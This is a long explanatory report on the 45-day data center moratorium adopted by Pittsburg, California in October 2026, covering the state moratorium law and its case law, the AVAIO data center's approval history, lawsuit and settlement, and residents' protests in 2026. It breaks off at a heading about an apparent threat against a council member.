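# The 45-day data center moratorium in Pittsburg, California, and the protests around it

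## Pittsburg and the California law on 45-day moratoriums

On Monday 26 October 2026, the city council of Pittsburg, California, voted unanimously to bar new data centers for 45 days. The vote, held at a special meeting, made Pittsburg the latest city in the San Francisco Bay Area to pause such projects, according to Quintana (2026), in *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium amidst heated pushback*. The moratorium did not apply to the data center that residents had come to oppose, a 99-megawatt project by the developer AVAIO Digital on a closed city golf course. The city approved that project in November 2024, according to the City of Pittsburg's *AVAIO Data Center* page. Police escorted protesters out of the meeting, which Hughes (2026), in *Pittsburg approves 45-day moratorium on data centers amid public backlash*, called contentious. Hughes described the measure as a halt to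 future phases of construction.

### The city, its council and data centers

Pittsburg is an industrial city in Contra Costa County, east of San Francisco. The town grew around coal and then steel, and took its name from the steel city of Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, but spells it without the final h. Ballot Book's *City of Pittsburg*, an undated page of election data, lists a population of 76,416, including 42,319 voters.

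Pittsburg's five elected council members hold all the city's lawmaking power and serve four-year terms. One of them serves as mayor for a year at a time. The mayor runs the meetings and signs documents but has no more authority than the other four members, according to the City of Pittsburg. Dionne Adams, on the council since 2022, was mayor when the council adopted the pause. Her colleagues had chosen her on 1 December 2025 (City of Pittsburg, 2025), so her year as mayor was due to end at about the same time as the 45 days. The other members who voted on the City of Pittsburg's *Ordinance No. 25-1533* (2025) that December were Banales, Killings, Kobata and Lopez.

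A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Websites, online payments and stored photographs have depended on data centers for decades. Artificial intelligence has raised demand for them because it takes so much computing. Developers train a large model on thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering each user's request then takes more computing. The chips draw electricity and give off heat, which has to be removed.

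Much of the public worry is about that electricity and the water that some cooling systems use. KESQ, a television station in the Southern California desert, reported that large server warehouses can draw more than a million gallons of water a day in hot weather. That figure describes the heaviest users and is a poor guide to any particular project in Pittsburg, whose water use would depend on its cooling system and the local climate. The station also cited a Gallup survey from the spring of 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed a data center near their homes and 27% favored one. A tracker of local restrictions had counted more than 70 efforts by the time of the broadcast, up from eight a year earlier.

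Many cities have no rules written for data centers. In Oakley, also in Contra Costa County, the municipal code neither regulated nor defined them, according to a staff report that Contra Costa News reproduced in April 2026. A council without such rules has to judge an application by rules written for warehouses or offices. California law lets such a council pause while it writes new rules.

### How Section 65858 works

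Changing a city's zoning, the rules on what can be built where, is slow. The city has to give notice and hold hearings, and most city ordinances then take effect only 30 days after final passage, according to Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9235*. A developer who hears that stricter rules are coming can get a permit under the old ones in the meantime.

In *Miller v. Board of Public Works* (1925), the California Supreme Court upheld a city's decision to revoke a permit for a four-family building. After issuing the permit, the city had passed an urgency ordinance (a local law that takes effect at once) against multifamily buildings in that area. The court reasoned that a zoning plan takes time to prepare, and that builders who rush in during its "incubation" could defeat it before it exists. The legislature later wrote the power to halt construction while a plan is being prepared into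 law, with limits, and the current version is Section 65858 of the Government Code. In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Court of Appeal traced that statute back to *Miller*.

The section does not mention data centers. The legislature last amended it in 2001, according to the City of Sebastopol's copy. Cities have used it against housing subdivisions and an adult bookstore. Under FindLaw's text, current to January 2026, a council may prohibit uses of land that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal that the city is considering or studying, or intends to study "within a reasonable time". A council must therefore at least intend to study such a proposal, but it need not have drafted new rules or begun the study.

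Adopting or extending a moratorium requires a four-fifths vote. In Pittsburg that means four of the five council members, so two votes against would block it. The council's unanimous vote was one more than it needed. Oakland's larger council needs seven votes each time, according to its city attorney, and Yassin (2026) pointed out in *Fife’s Moratorium Legislation Forwarded to Full Council* that two dissenters could also block the measure or any renewal there.

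The council must also write findings, or formal statements of fact, into the ordinance. It must find that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving additional subdivisions, use permits, building permits or similar permissions would result in that threat. General unease about an industry does not meet this standard. The California Attorney General (2023) warned, in a letter about cities that used such ordinances on housing, that an urgency ordinance without the required showings is invalid as a matter of law. The council must make the findings again each time it extends the ordinance. In one case, the California Court of Appeal (2011) concluded that a city council had extended an interim ordinance without making them, although the trial court had ruled for the city.

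The ordinance lasts 45 days once adopted. Ten days before it expires, the council must issue a written report on the measures taken to relieve the condition that led to the moratorium. As Yassin noted of Oakland's proposal, the report need not be a final analysis, and cities often expect to extend the moratorium.

To extend the moratorium, the council must give public notice, hold a hearing and get four votes again. It can first add 10 months and 15 days, and later one more year by the same procedure. The law allows no third extension, so the moratorium can last at most two years, including the original 45 days.

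Alternatively, a council can give notice and hold a hearing before it adopts the first 45 days. It may then extend the pause once, for 22 months and 15 days, which again brings the total to two years. This route starts more slowly, but the council has one fewer vote to win and does not have to defend the pause in public again after a year.

After Pittsburg's moratorium ends, the city may adopt another under Section 65858 only in response to an event or set of circumstances different from the one that led to the first.

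The dates below are for a pause adopted on 26 October 2026 and may be off by a day, depending on how a city attorney counts the days.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | The council adopts the pause with at least four votes |
| 30 November 2026 | The written report is due |
| 10 December 2026 | The pause expires unless the council has extended it |
| 25 October 2027 | A first extension of 10 months and 15 days ends |
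| 25 October 2028 | A second extension of one year ends, and with it the two-year limit |

Under the alternative route, the single long extension, counted from 10 December 2026, ends on the same day in October 2028. Each extension also requires its own report, due ten days before the extension expires.

City staff have 35 days, including Thanksgiving, before they must report publicly on what they have done. Oakley's experience gives some idea of how long it takes to write zoning rules for data centers. Its city attorney, Derek Cole, told his council in April 2026 that he hoped to finish by early fall and could have an ordinance ready to introduce by the end of the year, which he thought was faster than the law required. On that estimate, 45 days is far too short to write the rules, but long enough to prevent new approvals while the council decides whether it wants a longer pause.

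### What a city may stop, and when

Courts have read Section 65858 as allowing less than a complete shutdown of planning applications. The leading case began with a dispute that might be familiar to people in Pittsburg.

In 1997 Concorde Development applied to build 356 homes in San Juan Capistrano, in Orange County. The project was unpopular with its neighbors. Concorde alleged that they told council members to find a way to deny it or face the consequences at the next election, but the city disputed this. In June 1998 the council adopted a 45-day interim ordinance, which it extended the next month by 10 months and 15 days. The ordinance exempted development that the city had already approved, along with several other classes of project, and directed planners to suspend formal processing of the rest. Staff could still prepare studies, including environmental impact reports, but could hold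 no formal meetings or hearings on them. The city said it made no sense to spend money and staff time on an application when the general plan, its long-range policy for land use, was about to change.

The California Court of Appeal ruled for the builders in 1999. The judges reasoned that Section 65858 lets a city prohibit *uses* of land, and processing an application is not a use. Other state laws govern processing, and a city cannot change them through a temporary zoning measure. The judges also pointed out that the required findings concern the *approval* of permits. Approval gives a landowner the right to proceed, while an application only "starts the wheels rolling" and can still be denied.

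So a city under a moratorium must keep accepting and processing applications for the paused use, including environmental review, and may withhold only the final approval. Oakley's staff report described a broader ban, under which the city would not "receive, accept, process, or approve" any data center application. Refusing to accept or process applications seems to conflict with the 1999 ruling.

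The distinction matters to a developer because other deadlines still apply during a moratorium. In an earlier case, *Selinger v. City Council* (1989), the court held that a moratorium did not suspend the one-year deadline for a city to act on a pending application. The deadline had already passed when the city adopted its ordinance, and the application should have counted as approved by operation of law. A council that stops processing applications during a moratorium may therefore approve one by default.

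A second ruling concerns how early a city can impose a moratorium. In September 2016 Huntington Park, a small, crowded city in Los Angeles County, paused new charter schools for 45 days, and it extended the pause a month later. The city complained that three schools within a block of each other had jammed narrow streets and that its zoning code had no standards for charter schools. But nobody had applied to open another one. The city planner cited only "at least five inquiries" and some serious discussions over the previous year. The California Court of Appeal struck down the moratorium in *Cal. Charter Sch. Ass'n v. City of Huntington Park* (2019). The judges wrote that if processing a filed application is not an immediate threat, inquiries made before anyone files cannot be one either.

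They contrasted this with *Crown Motors v. City of Redding* (1991), in which the city would have approved a pending use permit within 30 days had it not passed an urgency ordinance. That threat was immediate, and the court upheld the ordinance. If an ordinance states facts that could reasonably amount to an urgency, judges will not examine whether those facts are true. But they decide for themselves, as a question of law, whether facts of that kind can amount to an urgency.

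This is hard to reconcile with how city officials tend to describe the section. Cole told Oakley's council that the law was meant to let policymakers work proactively, before any problems arise. Under the interpretation in the Huntington Park case, a city that acts well before any application may have acted too soon.

Under the same reading, Pittsburg's moratorium may be vulnerable because the council exempted the approved project, so the threat in its findings had to come from another data center. If a later phase or a rival project was close to approval on 26 October, the city was in roughly the same position as Redding. If those projects were still plans, a developer could argue that there was no immediate threat. The requirement also limits how much the section could help residents, since it concerns permissions that a city has not yet given. A project that already has its approvals raises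 a separate question of vested rights, the legal protection a developer acquires against rules adopted later.

Even if a short moratorium is legally flawed, a court will seldom rule in time to end it early. In the San Juan Capistrano case, the builders asked the appeals court to step in directly because an ordinary appeal would have outlasted the ordinance. The ruling still came a year and a day after the council adopted the ordinance, when the moratorium was nearly over. The Huntington Park ruling took more than two and a half years. The extended moratorium expired while the parties were still filing their briefs, but the judges decided the case anyway because disputes over such short-lived measures would otherwise escape review.

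## From closed golf course to approved data center, 2018 to 2025

The project exempted from the moratorium dates to spring 2018, when Pittsburg still owned Delta View, a public golf course south of West Leland Road. In May the council decided to close the course permanently, and in June it agreed to begin the process of bringing a 100-acre "technology park" to the land, according to Contra Costa News headlines from the time, which did not mention a data center.

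The technology park ended up smaller, at about 76 acres. The city set aside the rest of the course for recreation, including sports fields. John DeLacio, a principal at AVAIO, later told the council that the land was split evenly between recreation and economic development, though the developer's share is somewhat under half by area.

### The land sale

City planners still classed the site as a park. CEQAnet's *Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan*, an entry in the state's database of environmental reviews, records that the city expected to change the designation to "Employment Center Industrial", following the council's 2018 direction. The change came with a new general plan on 6 May 2024, according to the City of Pittsburg's *Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan*.

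The council had already agreed in July 2022 to sell part of the 175-acre course for $16.7 million, according to CommercialSearch's *$800M Data Center Campus Gets Green Light*. The buyer was a subsidiary of AVAIO Digital Partners, of Stamford, Connecticut.

The city sold AVAIO the land but deferred the payment, charging interest that the company owes whatever happens to the project. Critics later asked about a city "loan" to AVAIO. Jordan Davis, the city's director of community and economic development, responded in an email to a resident, which Contra Costa News published after a council meeting in June 2026. He called the arrangement a "seller-backed loan" but conceded that the word loan was a bit misleading, since the city gave AVAIO no money.

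Davis gave three reasons. AVAIO was spending heavily on studies and applications, and needed some control of the site to justify the expense. The city wanted to be able to take the land back if the project failed its environmental review or the council rejected it, and the sale documents give it that option. The Surplus Land Act, a state law on how public agencies dispose of land they no longer need, also set a deadline for the city to complete the sale. Davis did not give the date, but he wrote that AVAIO had to pay in full "very soon" to complete the purchase.

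He also mentioned that the price had fallen by more than a third, to about $10.5 million, but gave no reason in the email. For the 76 acres, that is roughly $137,000 an acre, down from about $219,000 at the original price.

Davis presented the deferral as a protection for the public, and it did mean that the city would keep the land if the project collapsed. But it also gave the council a financial interest in the project before the environmental study began. In 2024 the council had to judge whether the project was fit to approve, and as the seller it stood to collect some $10 million or more only if the project went ahead. Cities often sell land to a developer before they approve what the developer will build.

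### The review and the vote of 4 November 2024

That study began on 28 February 2024, when the city announced that it would prepare an environmental impact report (EIR) on a specific plan for the site. A specific plan is a set of development rules for one area, more detailed than the general plan. The city held two meetings on 14 March to hear what the report should cover, at 11 a.m. on Zoom and at 6 p.m. at City Hall, according to the City of Pittsburg's *Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan Project* (2024). The city published the draft on 3 July and took comments until 19 August. The final version followed on 30 August, and the planning commission recommended approval on 10 September.

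The city chose to write a program EIR, which studies a series of related projects in general terms and leaves details for later. The City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Availability and Notice of Completion* (2024) described Phase 1, the first building, as "assumed" to be a data center or another use the plan would permit.

AVAIO's plans were more definite. On the day the city announced its study, AVAIO's subsidiary Pittsburg Data Hub applied to the California Energy Commission, the state agency that licenses large power plants, for permission to install 37 diesel generators behind a data center on the site. The city maintained that the owner might still change its mind, depending on the Commission, the market and the limits of the site. That was true, and a city can reasonably write general rules before a developer has settled on a design. But the public documents therefore presented as an assumption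 what the developer had already drawn up in some detail.

The notice for the council's hearing was even vaguer. The City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2024) describes a technology park, a 12-lot subdivision and a zoning change, but does not use the words "data center." The city ran the notice in the East County Times at least ten days before the hearing and posted it at City Hall, at the library and on its website. It also sent copies to local service agencies and to people who had asked in writing for hearing notices, and used Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network, to reach subscribers living next to the property. The city's list of these steps does not include letters to nearby homes.

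The draft EIR disclosed the data center, and Davis wrote that the city had held community meetings from 2018 onward, so none of this amounts to concealment. But these channels mostly reach people who already follow city business. In June 2026 many residents told the council that they had learned of the project only in the previous few weeks, from social media and an online petition. The project's name also made it harder to tell what was being built. Keesha Johnson, a homeowner quoted in *East Bay Official Says She's Gotten Death Threats* (Maxwell, 2026), had thought she knew what a technology park was until she saw the pictures.

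The council approved the project 5–0 on 4 November 2024, in a vote covering two measures, after a hearing at which several members of the public spoke against it.

The first was a resolution, which took effect on its own. In it, the council certified that the program EIR met the requirements of the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). The council also adopted findings about the project's effects and a mitigation monitoring and reporting program, which lists the measures that the developer must carry out and the city must check. It also approved a vesting tentative map, which divides the 76.38 acres into 12 lots and gives the developer some protection against later changes in the rules.

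The second measure was an ordinance that rezoned the land from limited industrial to "planned development" and adopted the specific plan. An ordinance needs two readings, and the council only introduced this one on 4 November. The City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Determination* (2024), a form that an agency files after approving a project under CEQA, therefore exists in two versions, one with an approval date of 4 November and the other with 18 November. Most news reports give 4 November, which is correct for the EIR and the map but two weeks too early for the zoning.

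Both forms record a conclusion that the project would have no significant effect on the environment once the developer had carried out the mitigation measures. An agency that approves a project despite serious remaining harm has to adopt a "statement of overriding considerations" explaining why the benefits justify it. Because of the conclusion on the forms, the council did not need one, and Pittsburg adopted none. Filing the form starts a 30-day period in which opponents can sue under CEQA. Residents who first heard of the data center in 2026 were well over a year too late to challenge the 2024 study that way.

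The specific plan also made the zoning administrator, a city official, responsible for approving the buildings instead of the council. The administrator must approve an application if it meets the plan's standards, fits the permitted uses and has the infrastructure it needs. Opponents can appeal to the planning commission. The draft plan had the administrator approve buildings "without public notice and without the need to hold a public hearing". Three days before the vote, John Funderburg (2024), an assistant director in Davis's department, wrote the council a memo, *Pittsburg Technology Park and Specific Plan*, proposing to strike those words. He called the edit non-substantive because the municipal code already required a hearing with public notice.

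It was a real improvement on the draft, but the hearing it gave the public was narrow. The official had to approve any building that followed the plan, even if the neighbors disliked data centers. The plan still let the administrator change building heights or setbacks by up to 10% without a hearing. Later buildings that followed the plan would need no further environmental review, except for effects peculiar to the building or its site. The November 2024 vote was therefore the last one the plan required of the council before construction, and the document the council voted on described the data center as an assumption.

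### What the council's vote allowed

AVAIO calls the Phase 1 data center Perseus, but it is named the Pittsburg Data Hub in state and city documents. The three-story building is 347,740 square feet, although the figure in several news reports is 300,000. Its site covers about 22 of the 76 acres, north of the Contra Costa Canal. Each floor would hold two large rooms of servers with their own electrical rooms, according to CEQAnet's *AVAIO Pittsburg Backup Generating Facility*. The rest would contain offices, storage and a loading dock. AVAIO would rent the space to private clients, who would install their own machines. The company expects 20 to 30 people to work there and another 12 to 15 to visit each day, including deliveries.

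AVAIO plans to put an electrical substation, a switching station for the utility PG&E and a short transmission line next to the building. A yard on the west side would hold the 37 diesel generators, each rated at 3 megawatts (MW). The California Energy Commission lists 36 of them as backup for the servers and one for the offices, lighting and safety systems. They would run when the city's own utility, the Pittsburg Power Company, could not supply the building, and they would not be connected to the grid.

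The Center for Biological Diversity, a national conservation group that later sued the city, said the property was directly beside a housing area, 200 feet from a church and 640 feet from a junior high school. Davis put the data center more than 400 feet from the nearest residential property line. The two accounts are compatible because the Center measured from the edge of the whole 76-acre property and Davis measured from the building.

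Phases 2 and 3 would take up the 54 acres south of the canal. The EIR assumed one warehouse in each, of 368,551 and 392,567 square feet respectively, which would bring the finished park to about 1.1 million square feet of buildings. But the zoning lets the owner put a data center, a factory or a distribution warehouse in any of the three phases.

The choice greatly affects employment. The EIR projected about 1,582 employees across the site once Phase 3 was complete, with Perseus accounting for no more than 30 of them. If the owner built data centers in all three phases and staffed each like the first, the site would employ fewer than 100 people. AVAIO seems to favor this option. In a December 2025 press release, AVAIO Digital (2025) described Perseus as a 76-acre data center development, and the company has raised the possibility of expanding from 99 MW to as much as 500 MW.

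AVAIO expected construction to start in 2025 and power to reach the building in 2027, according to *AVAIO Digital Partners Achieves Major Milestone for Pittsburg Technology Park* (2024), a company announcement that Contra Costa News reprinted a month after the vote. The announcement listed Perseus at 92 MW.

### What the Energy Commission decided

Before construction could start, AVAIO needed a state license or an exemption for its backup generators. In California, only the Energy Commission can license a thermal power plant (one that makes electricity from heat, usually by burning fuel) of 50 MW or more, and a large enough group of backup generators counts as one. The Commission can grant a plant between 50 and 100 MW a "small power plant exemption" from state licensing if it finds that building and running the plant would cause no substantial harm to the environment or to energy resources.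 The local government then decides whether to permit the plant.

The application that AVAIO's subsidiary filed in February 2024 took 21 months. California Energy Commission staff published their environmental study on 14 October 2025, took comments until 13 November and issued a final version on 21 November, according to Jahani's (2025) staff presentation to the commissioners, *Small Power Plant Exemption (SPPE) for AVAIO Pittsburg Backup Generating Facility*. The Commission granted the exemption on 8 December, according to its *Notice of Determination* (2025).

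The California Energy Commission's *Notice of Intent to Adopt a Mitigated Negative Declaration* states that the study covered both the data center and the generators. The study was a mitigated negative declaration rather than another EIR. An agency may use this shorter document when it concludes that a project will do no significant harm once the developer adopts certain measures. The Commission left the city to oversee those measures.

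The next day AVAIO announced that the Commission had approved 99 MW, the capacity AVAIO intends to deliver in 2027. But the Commission had exempted the project from its licensing process, not awarded it a power supply. The order in the California Energy Commission's *Backup Materials for Agenda Item No 10* (2025) concerns up to 92 MW of emergency generation, which it equates with the most electricity the data center would ever need. Both figures could be right if the grid connection can carry slightly more than the building can use.

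Projects with more than 100 MW of generators cannot get an exemption. The thirty-seven 3 MW generators add up to 111 MW, but the Commission counted 92 MW because the generators could serve only the data center. A second building of the same size would probably need its own generators and therefore its own application.

On 11 December 2025, three days after the state's decision, the zoning administrator approved the design of the building, the generators and the substation, according to the City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Determination* (2025). On 12 February 2026, the administrator approved AVAIO's changes, which moved the power line's connection to a different transmission line nearby and rearranged the site to make room for wetlands that the regional water board required. The City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Determination* (2026) calls the changes minor and records an updated mitigation program.

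### The lawsuit

By that time the project had been in court for a year. The Center for Biological Diversity had objected in writing to both versions of the EIR and had spoken at both hearings. On 2 December 2024, four weeks after the council's vote, the center sued the city in Contra Costa County Superior Court. It asked the court to cancel the certification of the EIR and every approval based on it, and to stop any construction until the city had complied with CEQA.

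Much of the Center for Biological Diversity's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate* concerns the warehouses, despite its later reputation as a challenge to the data center. The Center argued that the city had zoned the land for distribution warehouses, which could bring thousands of truck trips a day, but had based its conclusions on a data center that the city's own EIR described as speculative. It also argued that the city had not properly studied the data center, particularly its demand for water.

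The petition made eleven complaints about the EIR. The table lists each one with whatever the parties agreed for the Phase 1 data center when they settled a year later.

| Subject | The Center's complaint about the EIR | Settlement terms for Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Project description | It did not describe the whole project and split the review into pieces | None for the data center, but a new EIR for any warehouse |
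| Greenhouse gases | It omitted some emissions and used a threshold meant for housing and mixed-use projects | Carbon-free power or credits, solar panels, $750,000 for climate projects |
| Traffic | It did not fully analyze traffic or include feasible ways to reduce it | Chargers for electric cars |
| Air quality | It never determined whether pollution would exceed the threshold for a significant effect | Cleaner construction engines, limits on idling, dust control |
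| Water quality | It missed sources of pollution and relied on vague measures to control runoff | None |
| Water supply | It did not assess the data center's likely demand or the effect of climate change on supply | Recycled water for cooling and landscaping |
| Wildlife | It did not fully assess harm to five named species or to animals that cross the canal | Surveys for turtles and owls, among other measures |
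| Noise | It relied on vague measures and put some of them off until later | Louvers, insulated panels, quieter fans, rooftop screens |
| Wildfire | It did not fully assess the risk of new fires or the danger to residents | None |
| Cumulative effects | It did not consider the full range of other projects in and around the city | None |
| Replies to the public | The city did not properly answer the comments it received | None |

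In a second count, the Center alleged that the council had not explained in its findings how it got from the evidence to its conclusions.

The air quality complaint looks stronger than some of the others because the Center could quote the EIR itself, which stated that "a guarantee cannot be made" that pollution from future development would stay below the thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with a finding of no significant effect, although the city could answer that a program EIR leaves such calculations to later studies. The complaint about replies to the public rested partly on how quickly the city had issued the final EIR, eleven days after comments closed. By the Center's account, the city had added one sentence to the project description, pasted in some general plan policies and made minor changes to an appendix.

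The two sides disagreed about which wildfire hazard zones the site was in. According to the petition, about 5 acres were in a "very high" fire hazard zone and another 11 in a "high" one. Davis, citing the EIR, wrote in 2026 that no part of the site was in a "very high" zone and that only a small area in the southeast, outside Phase 1, was in a "high" one. The parties settled before a judge ruled on this or any of the other complaints.

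### The settlement

In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Joint Ex Parte Application for Stay Pending Settlement* (2025), which has the full agreement attached, all the parties asked the court to suspend the case. Lawyers for the city and AVAIO dated their signatures 11 December 2025, the day the zoning administrator approved the building. The Center would drop the suit only after the city had adopted the new measures for the data center and a resolution on future warehouses, and the time for legal challenges to both had run out.

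Several of the terms are looser than news reports suggested. The reports summarized the terms as 100% renewable energy, rooftop solar, recycled water, zero-emission construction equipment and wildlife monitoring.

The energy clause calls for carbon-free electricity, which can include nuclear power as well as renewables. The owner or its customer can join a program that supplies such electricity, or buy renewable energy credits. Each credit certifies that a certain amount of renewable power went onto a grid somewhere, and a company can buy credits separately from the power it uses. The data center could therefore meet the requirement while running on the ordinary mix of grid electricity. The Center cannot enforce this clause under the agreement, because it is enforceable only through the city's mitigation program, once the city has written it into that program.

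The construction clause requires generators and large diesel machines to be either zero-emission or fitted with Tier 4 engines, which are diesel engines that meet strict pollution limits. The same rule applies to smaller machines once grading is complete or the site has an electrical hookup. The city may grant an exemption if the owner asks at least two equipment fleets in the region, shows that suitable machines are not reasonably available, and offsets the pollution elsewhere.

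Solar panels must cover 90% of the undisturbed roof and of the parking spaces, except where mechanical equipment, safety corridors or shade get in the way. Data centers tend to have a lot of machinery on the roof, so the panels may cover much less than 90% of it. The agreement also requires an average "power usage effectiveness" of "at least 1.27". Power usage effectiveness is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a lower number is better. The parties presumably meant 1.27 or lower, because the literal wording would forbid a more efficient building.

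The water clause is firmer, requiring that cooling and landscaping use only recycled water unless the utility cannot supply enough. AVAIO had already announced in December 2024 that it had commitments for recycled water, so the clause mainly let the Center enforce what the company had promised. The same is true of dust control and much of the wildlife protection, which come from plans that AVAIO filed with the Energy Commission in February 2024.

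The agreement requires a biologist to survey the site for western pond turtles no more than 24 hours before work starts and move any found. Biologists must also survey for burrowing owls on the site and within 500 meters of it, and set buffers around active nests. The agreement has no detailed procedures specific to the hawks, kites and frogs in the Center's petition.

The $750,000 goes to a foundation the Center chooses, for grants to a nonprofit called Open Opportunities or a similar group. The money is for sustainability planning and climate resilience, with priority for disadvantaged communities in Pittsburg. AVAIO owes the money only if it builds, with half due within 90 days of taking out its first building permit and the rest within 90 days of the first certificate of occupancy.

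The Center won a more substantial concession for the later phases. The resolution attached to the agreement requires a new EIR for any warehouse or logistics center that needs the city's discretionary approval, and that report may not rely on the conclusions of the 2024 EIR. Warehouses would also have to meet their own list of conditions, including zero-emission vehicles for at least a quarter of their trucks. The new EIR requirement answers the Center's main complaint about the 2024 report, but it does not cover data centers. If AVAIO wanted to build a second and third data center south of the canal, the resolution would not guarantee an EIR for them. The Energy Commission would probably get involved because of their backup generators, but it had studied the first data center without preparing an EIR.

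In exchange, the Center dropped its opposition to Phase 1. It promised not to challenge the data center or object to it in any proceeding, not to encourage its members to object, and not to support anyone else who did. The agreement lists a moratorium among the proceedings covered. If the Center broke the promise, failed to correct the breach within 30 days and then lost in court, AVAIO and the city would be free of their remaining obligations.

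The Center kept the right to fight Phases 2 and 3 and to take positions on general rules not aimed at the project. Its ordinary members could still object to Phase 1 as individuals. But the Center, the only group that had sued the city over the data center, could no longer help residents stop Phase 1 when they began to organize in 2026.

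## Residents organize against the project, June to September 2026

Residents of Pittsburg began to organize against the data center in June 2026, 19 months after the council's vote. The project already had its main approvals by then, but many opponents had only just heard of it.

### A petition and a coalition

One of them was Amhari Perkins, a mother of two and lifelong Pittsburg resident. She learned of the data center from a council member's Facebook post, according to Local News Matters. The site was near her daughter's school, and she recalled in KQED's *‘They’ve Been Very Quiet’* having trouble sleeping at night and wondering who else knew. On 9 June she started a petition on Change.org.

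The petition, *Stop the data center from coming to Pittsburg CA*, asks the city to halt the project and find another use for the land, such as parks, small businesses, restaurants or places for families to gather. It does not ask for a moratorium. It acknowledges that the project went through environmental review and says it is not against technology. But it calls the data center "proposed" and does not mention the 2024 vote or the part of the golf course that the city had set aside for sports fields.

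The petition had nearly 10,000 signatures by 14 June and 14,008 around the time of the next day's council meeting, according to Contra Costa News. The 14,008 signatures equal about a third of the number of voters in Pittsburg, but people can sign from anywhere, so the total does not show how many signers lived in the city. The petition later reached 27,273 signatures.

Mark Linde, 68, another lifelong resident, had been rallying his neighbors on Nextdoor for several weeks. Unlike Perkins, Linde had known about the development since 2018 and had gone to many meetings to complain that residents had too little say in it. His experience supports the city's claim that the information was available, but it also suggests that turning up early, as the residents' critics later advised, had little effect.

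After the petition quickly gained signatures, Perkins formed the Stop Pittsburg Data Center coalition, which urged people to speak at council meetings. Pauline Johnson, another member, told KQED that the group was not entirely against AI or data centers. She objected that many of these projects go to communities with limited resources instead of high-income places like Walnut Creek and Danville.

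Her argument follows decades of campaigns by Contra Costa County residents against refineries and other polluters. In KQED's *‘In the Shadow of a Refinery’*, activists described data centers as a similar fight. Davis, the city's development director, agreed with Johnson that Pittsburg had taken on burdens that wealthier towns avoided, but he did not think the data center was another one. Contra Costa News' *Pittsburg Launches Webpage on AVAIO Data Center* (2026) published his June email to a resident in full. In it, he called the project an advantage, in contrast to the Keller Canyon landfill and services, such as detox centers, that he thought Pittsburg shouldered for richer communities.

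Perkins later ran for the council. On 7 October the environmental campaign group Food & Water Action endorsed her along with Alvin Nelson and Sonja Shephard, as Bove (2026) announced in *Food & Water Action Endorses Data Center Fighters for Pittsburg City Council*.

### The council meeting of 15 June

The day before the meeting, Contra Costa News publisher Mike Burkholder criticized the city in an editorial, *Pittsburg's Tone Deaf Response to Data Center Concerns* (2026). He wrote that officials had responded to legitimate questions with social media graphics, short videos and talking points. He thought they should have expected the anger, since Oakley had faced similar opposition in January.

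Burkholder recalled that Wolfgang Croskey, president of the local chamber of commerce, and Nancy Parent, the city treasurer, had also raised concerns about the process at the November 2024 hearing and predicted public opposition. Burkholder suggested that the council at least consider a temporary moratorium on future applications, and the council adopted a similar measure four months later.

Estimates of the crowd on Monday 15 June differ by a factor of two. Contra Costa News reported more than 200 people and Local News Matters more than 300. Maxwell, citing the television station KPIX, later gave a figure of about 400. Burkholder also wrote of "400 angry people" in a second Contra Costa News editorial, *Threats and Intimidation Have No Place at City Hall* (2026), although his site's news report had the lowest count. People coming and going over a long evening could explain some of the difference.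 The reports agree that the council heard more than 100 comments. At 90 seconds each, that fits the two and a half to three hours they lasted.

Residents spoke during the general public comment period. Speakers accused council members of staring blankly and not paying attention, but the members had little freedom to answer because California's open-meeting law generally stops a council from discussing matters not listed on its agenda. They could have asked to put a moratorium on a future agenda, but Contra Costa News noted that none of them did.

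Mayor Dionne Adams opened by calling the residents' questions reasonable and said she assumed staff would follow up on them. John DeLacio of AVAIO then thanked the council and staff for being "great partners", at a time when some people thought the city was too close to the company. He described more than six years of planning and community input, and said the project would use only recycled water and carbon-free electricity and would not affect residents at all. The crowd made it difficult for him to continue, and Adams called a recess.

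Tim Sbranti, executive director of the Contra Costa Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents construction unions, told the city council that his members fully supported the project. He listed 14 agencies and city departments that had reviewed it over eight years, including the county health department, the regional air district and the US Army Corps of Engineers.

The list shows that the project had been examined. But the eight years go back to the closing of the golf course, long before the city studied a data center. Sbranti also encouraged the council and staff to publish the information from all these reviews, which many opponents wanted too.

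Croskey told the council that people had come because of a bad process, not because of a data center. Judging by the comments, that was only partly true. Many speakers complained that they had been left out, but others objected to the building itself because of its likely noise, its demand for water and power, or the small number of permanent jobs.

The speakers included teachers and leaders from the Pittsburg school district, parents, and members of the progressive group Indivisible Resisters Contra Costa. Some came from Concord, Martinez and Walnut Creek. Miguel Alvarado, speaking through a translator, argued that the project would bring in outside workers, worsen traffic and endanger schoolchildren, according to KTVU's *Pittsburg controversy over data center on old Delta View Golf Course*. He proposed moving such projects to Lafayette or Walnut Creek.

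Burkholder complained afterwards that speakers had been describing projects in other states. He was right about some of them. Sonia Karem, for example, told the council that data centers need millions of gallons of water a day for cooling, far more than the city projected for this one.

### What the speakers asked for

Many speakers wanted the council to reconsider the project altogether. Others made narrower requests, including a two-year moratorium, but the reports differ on what it would have covered. Local News Matters reported that Linde asked for a moratorium on "the data center development", while Contra Costa News reported a request for one on Phases 2 and 3.

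Under Section 65858, the council could have imposed a two-year moratorium on the later phases if it had the votes and could make the required findings. A moratorium on the approved data center, however, would have raised the question of AVAIO's vested rights.

Linde also asked for a citizens' oversight committee. Contra Costa News wrote that the committee would watch over endangered wildlife and the $750,000 that AVAIO had agreed to pay under its settlement with the Center for Biological Diversity. The council could have set up the committee at little cost, but the committee would have had little formal control over the money because the settlement lets the Center choose the foundation that distributes it.

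Residents also asked for the planning commission and the council to review projects in public, in place of the zoning administrator. The request came too late for Phase 1, because the administrator had already approved the design. The council would probably have had to amend the specific plan to make this change for the later phases.

The speakers' most modest request was for the city to post a four-by-eight-foot sign on any property where someone proposed a major project, much as real estate developers do. They also promised to return to every council meeting and to change its makeup in the November election.

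### The apparent threat against Lopez

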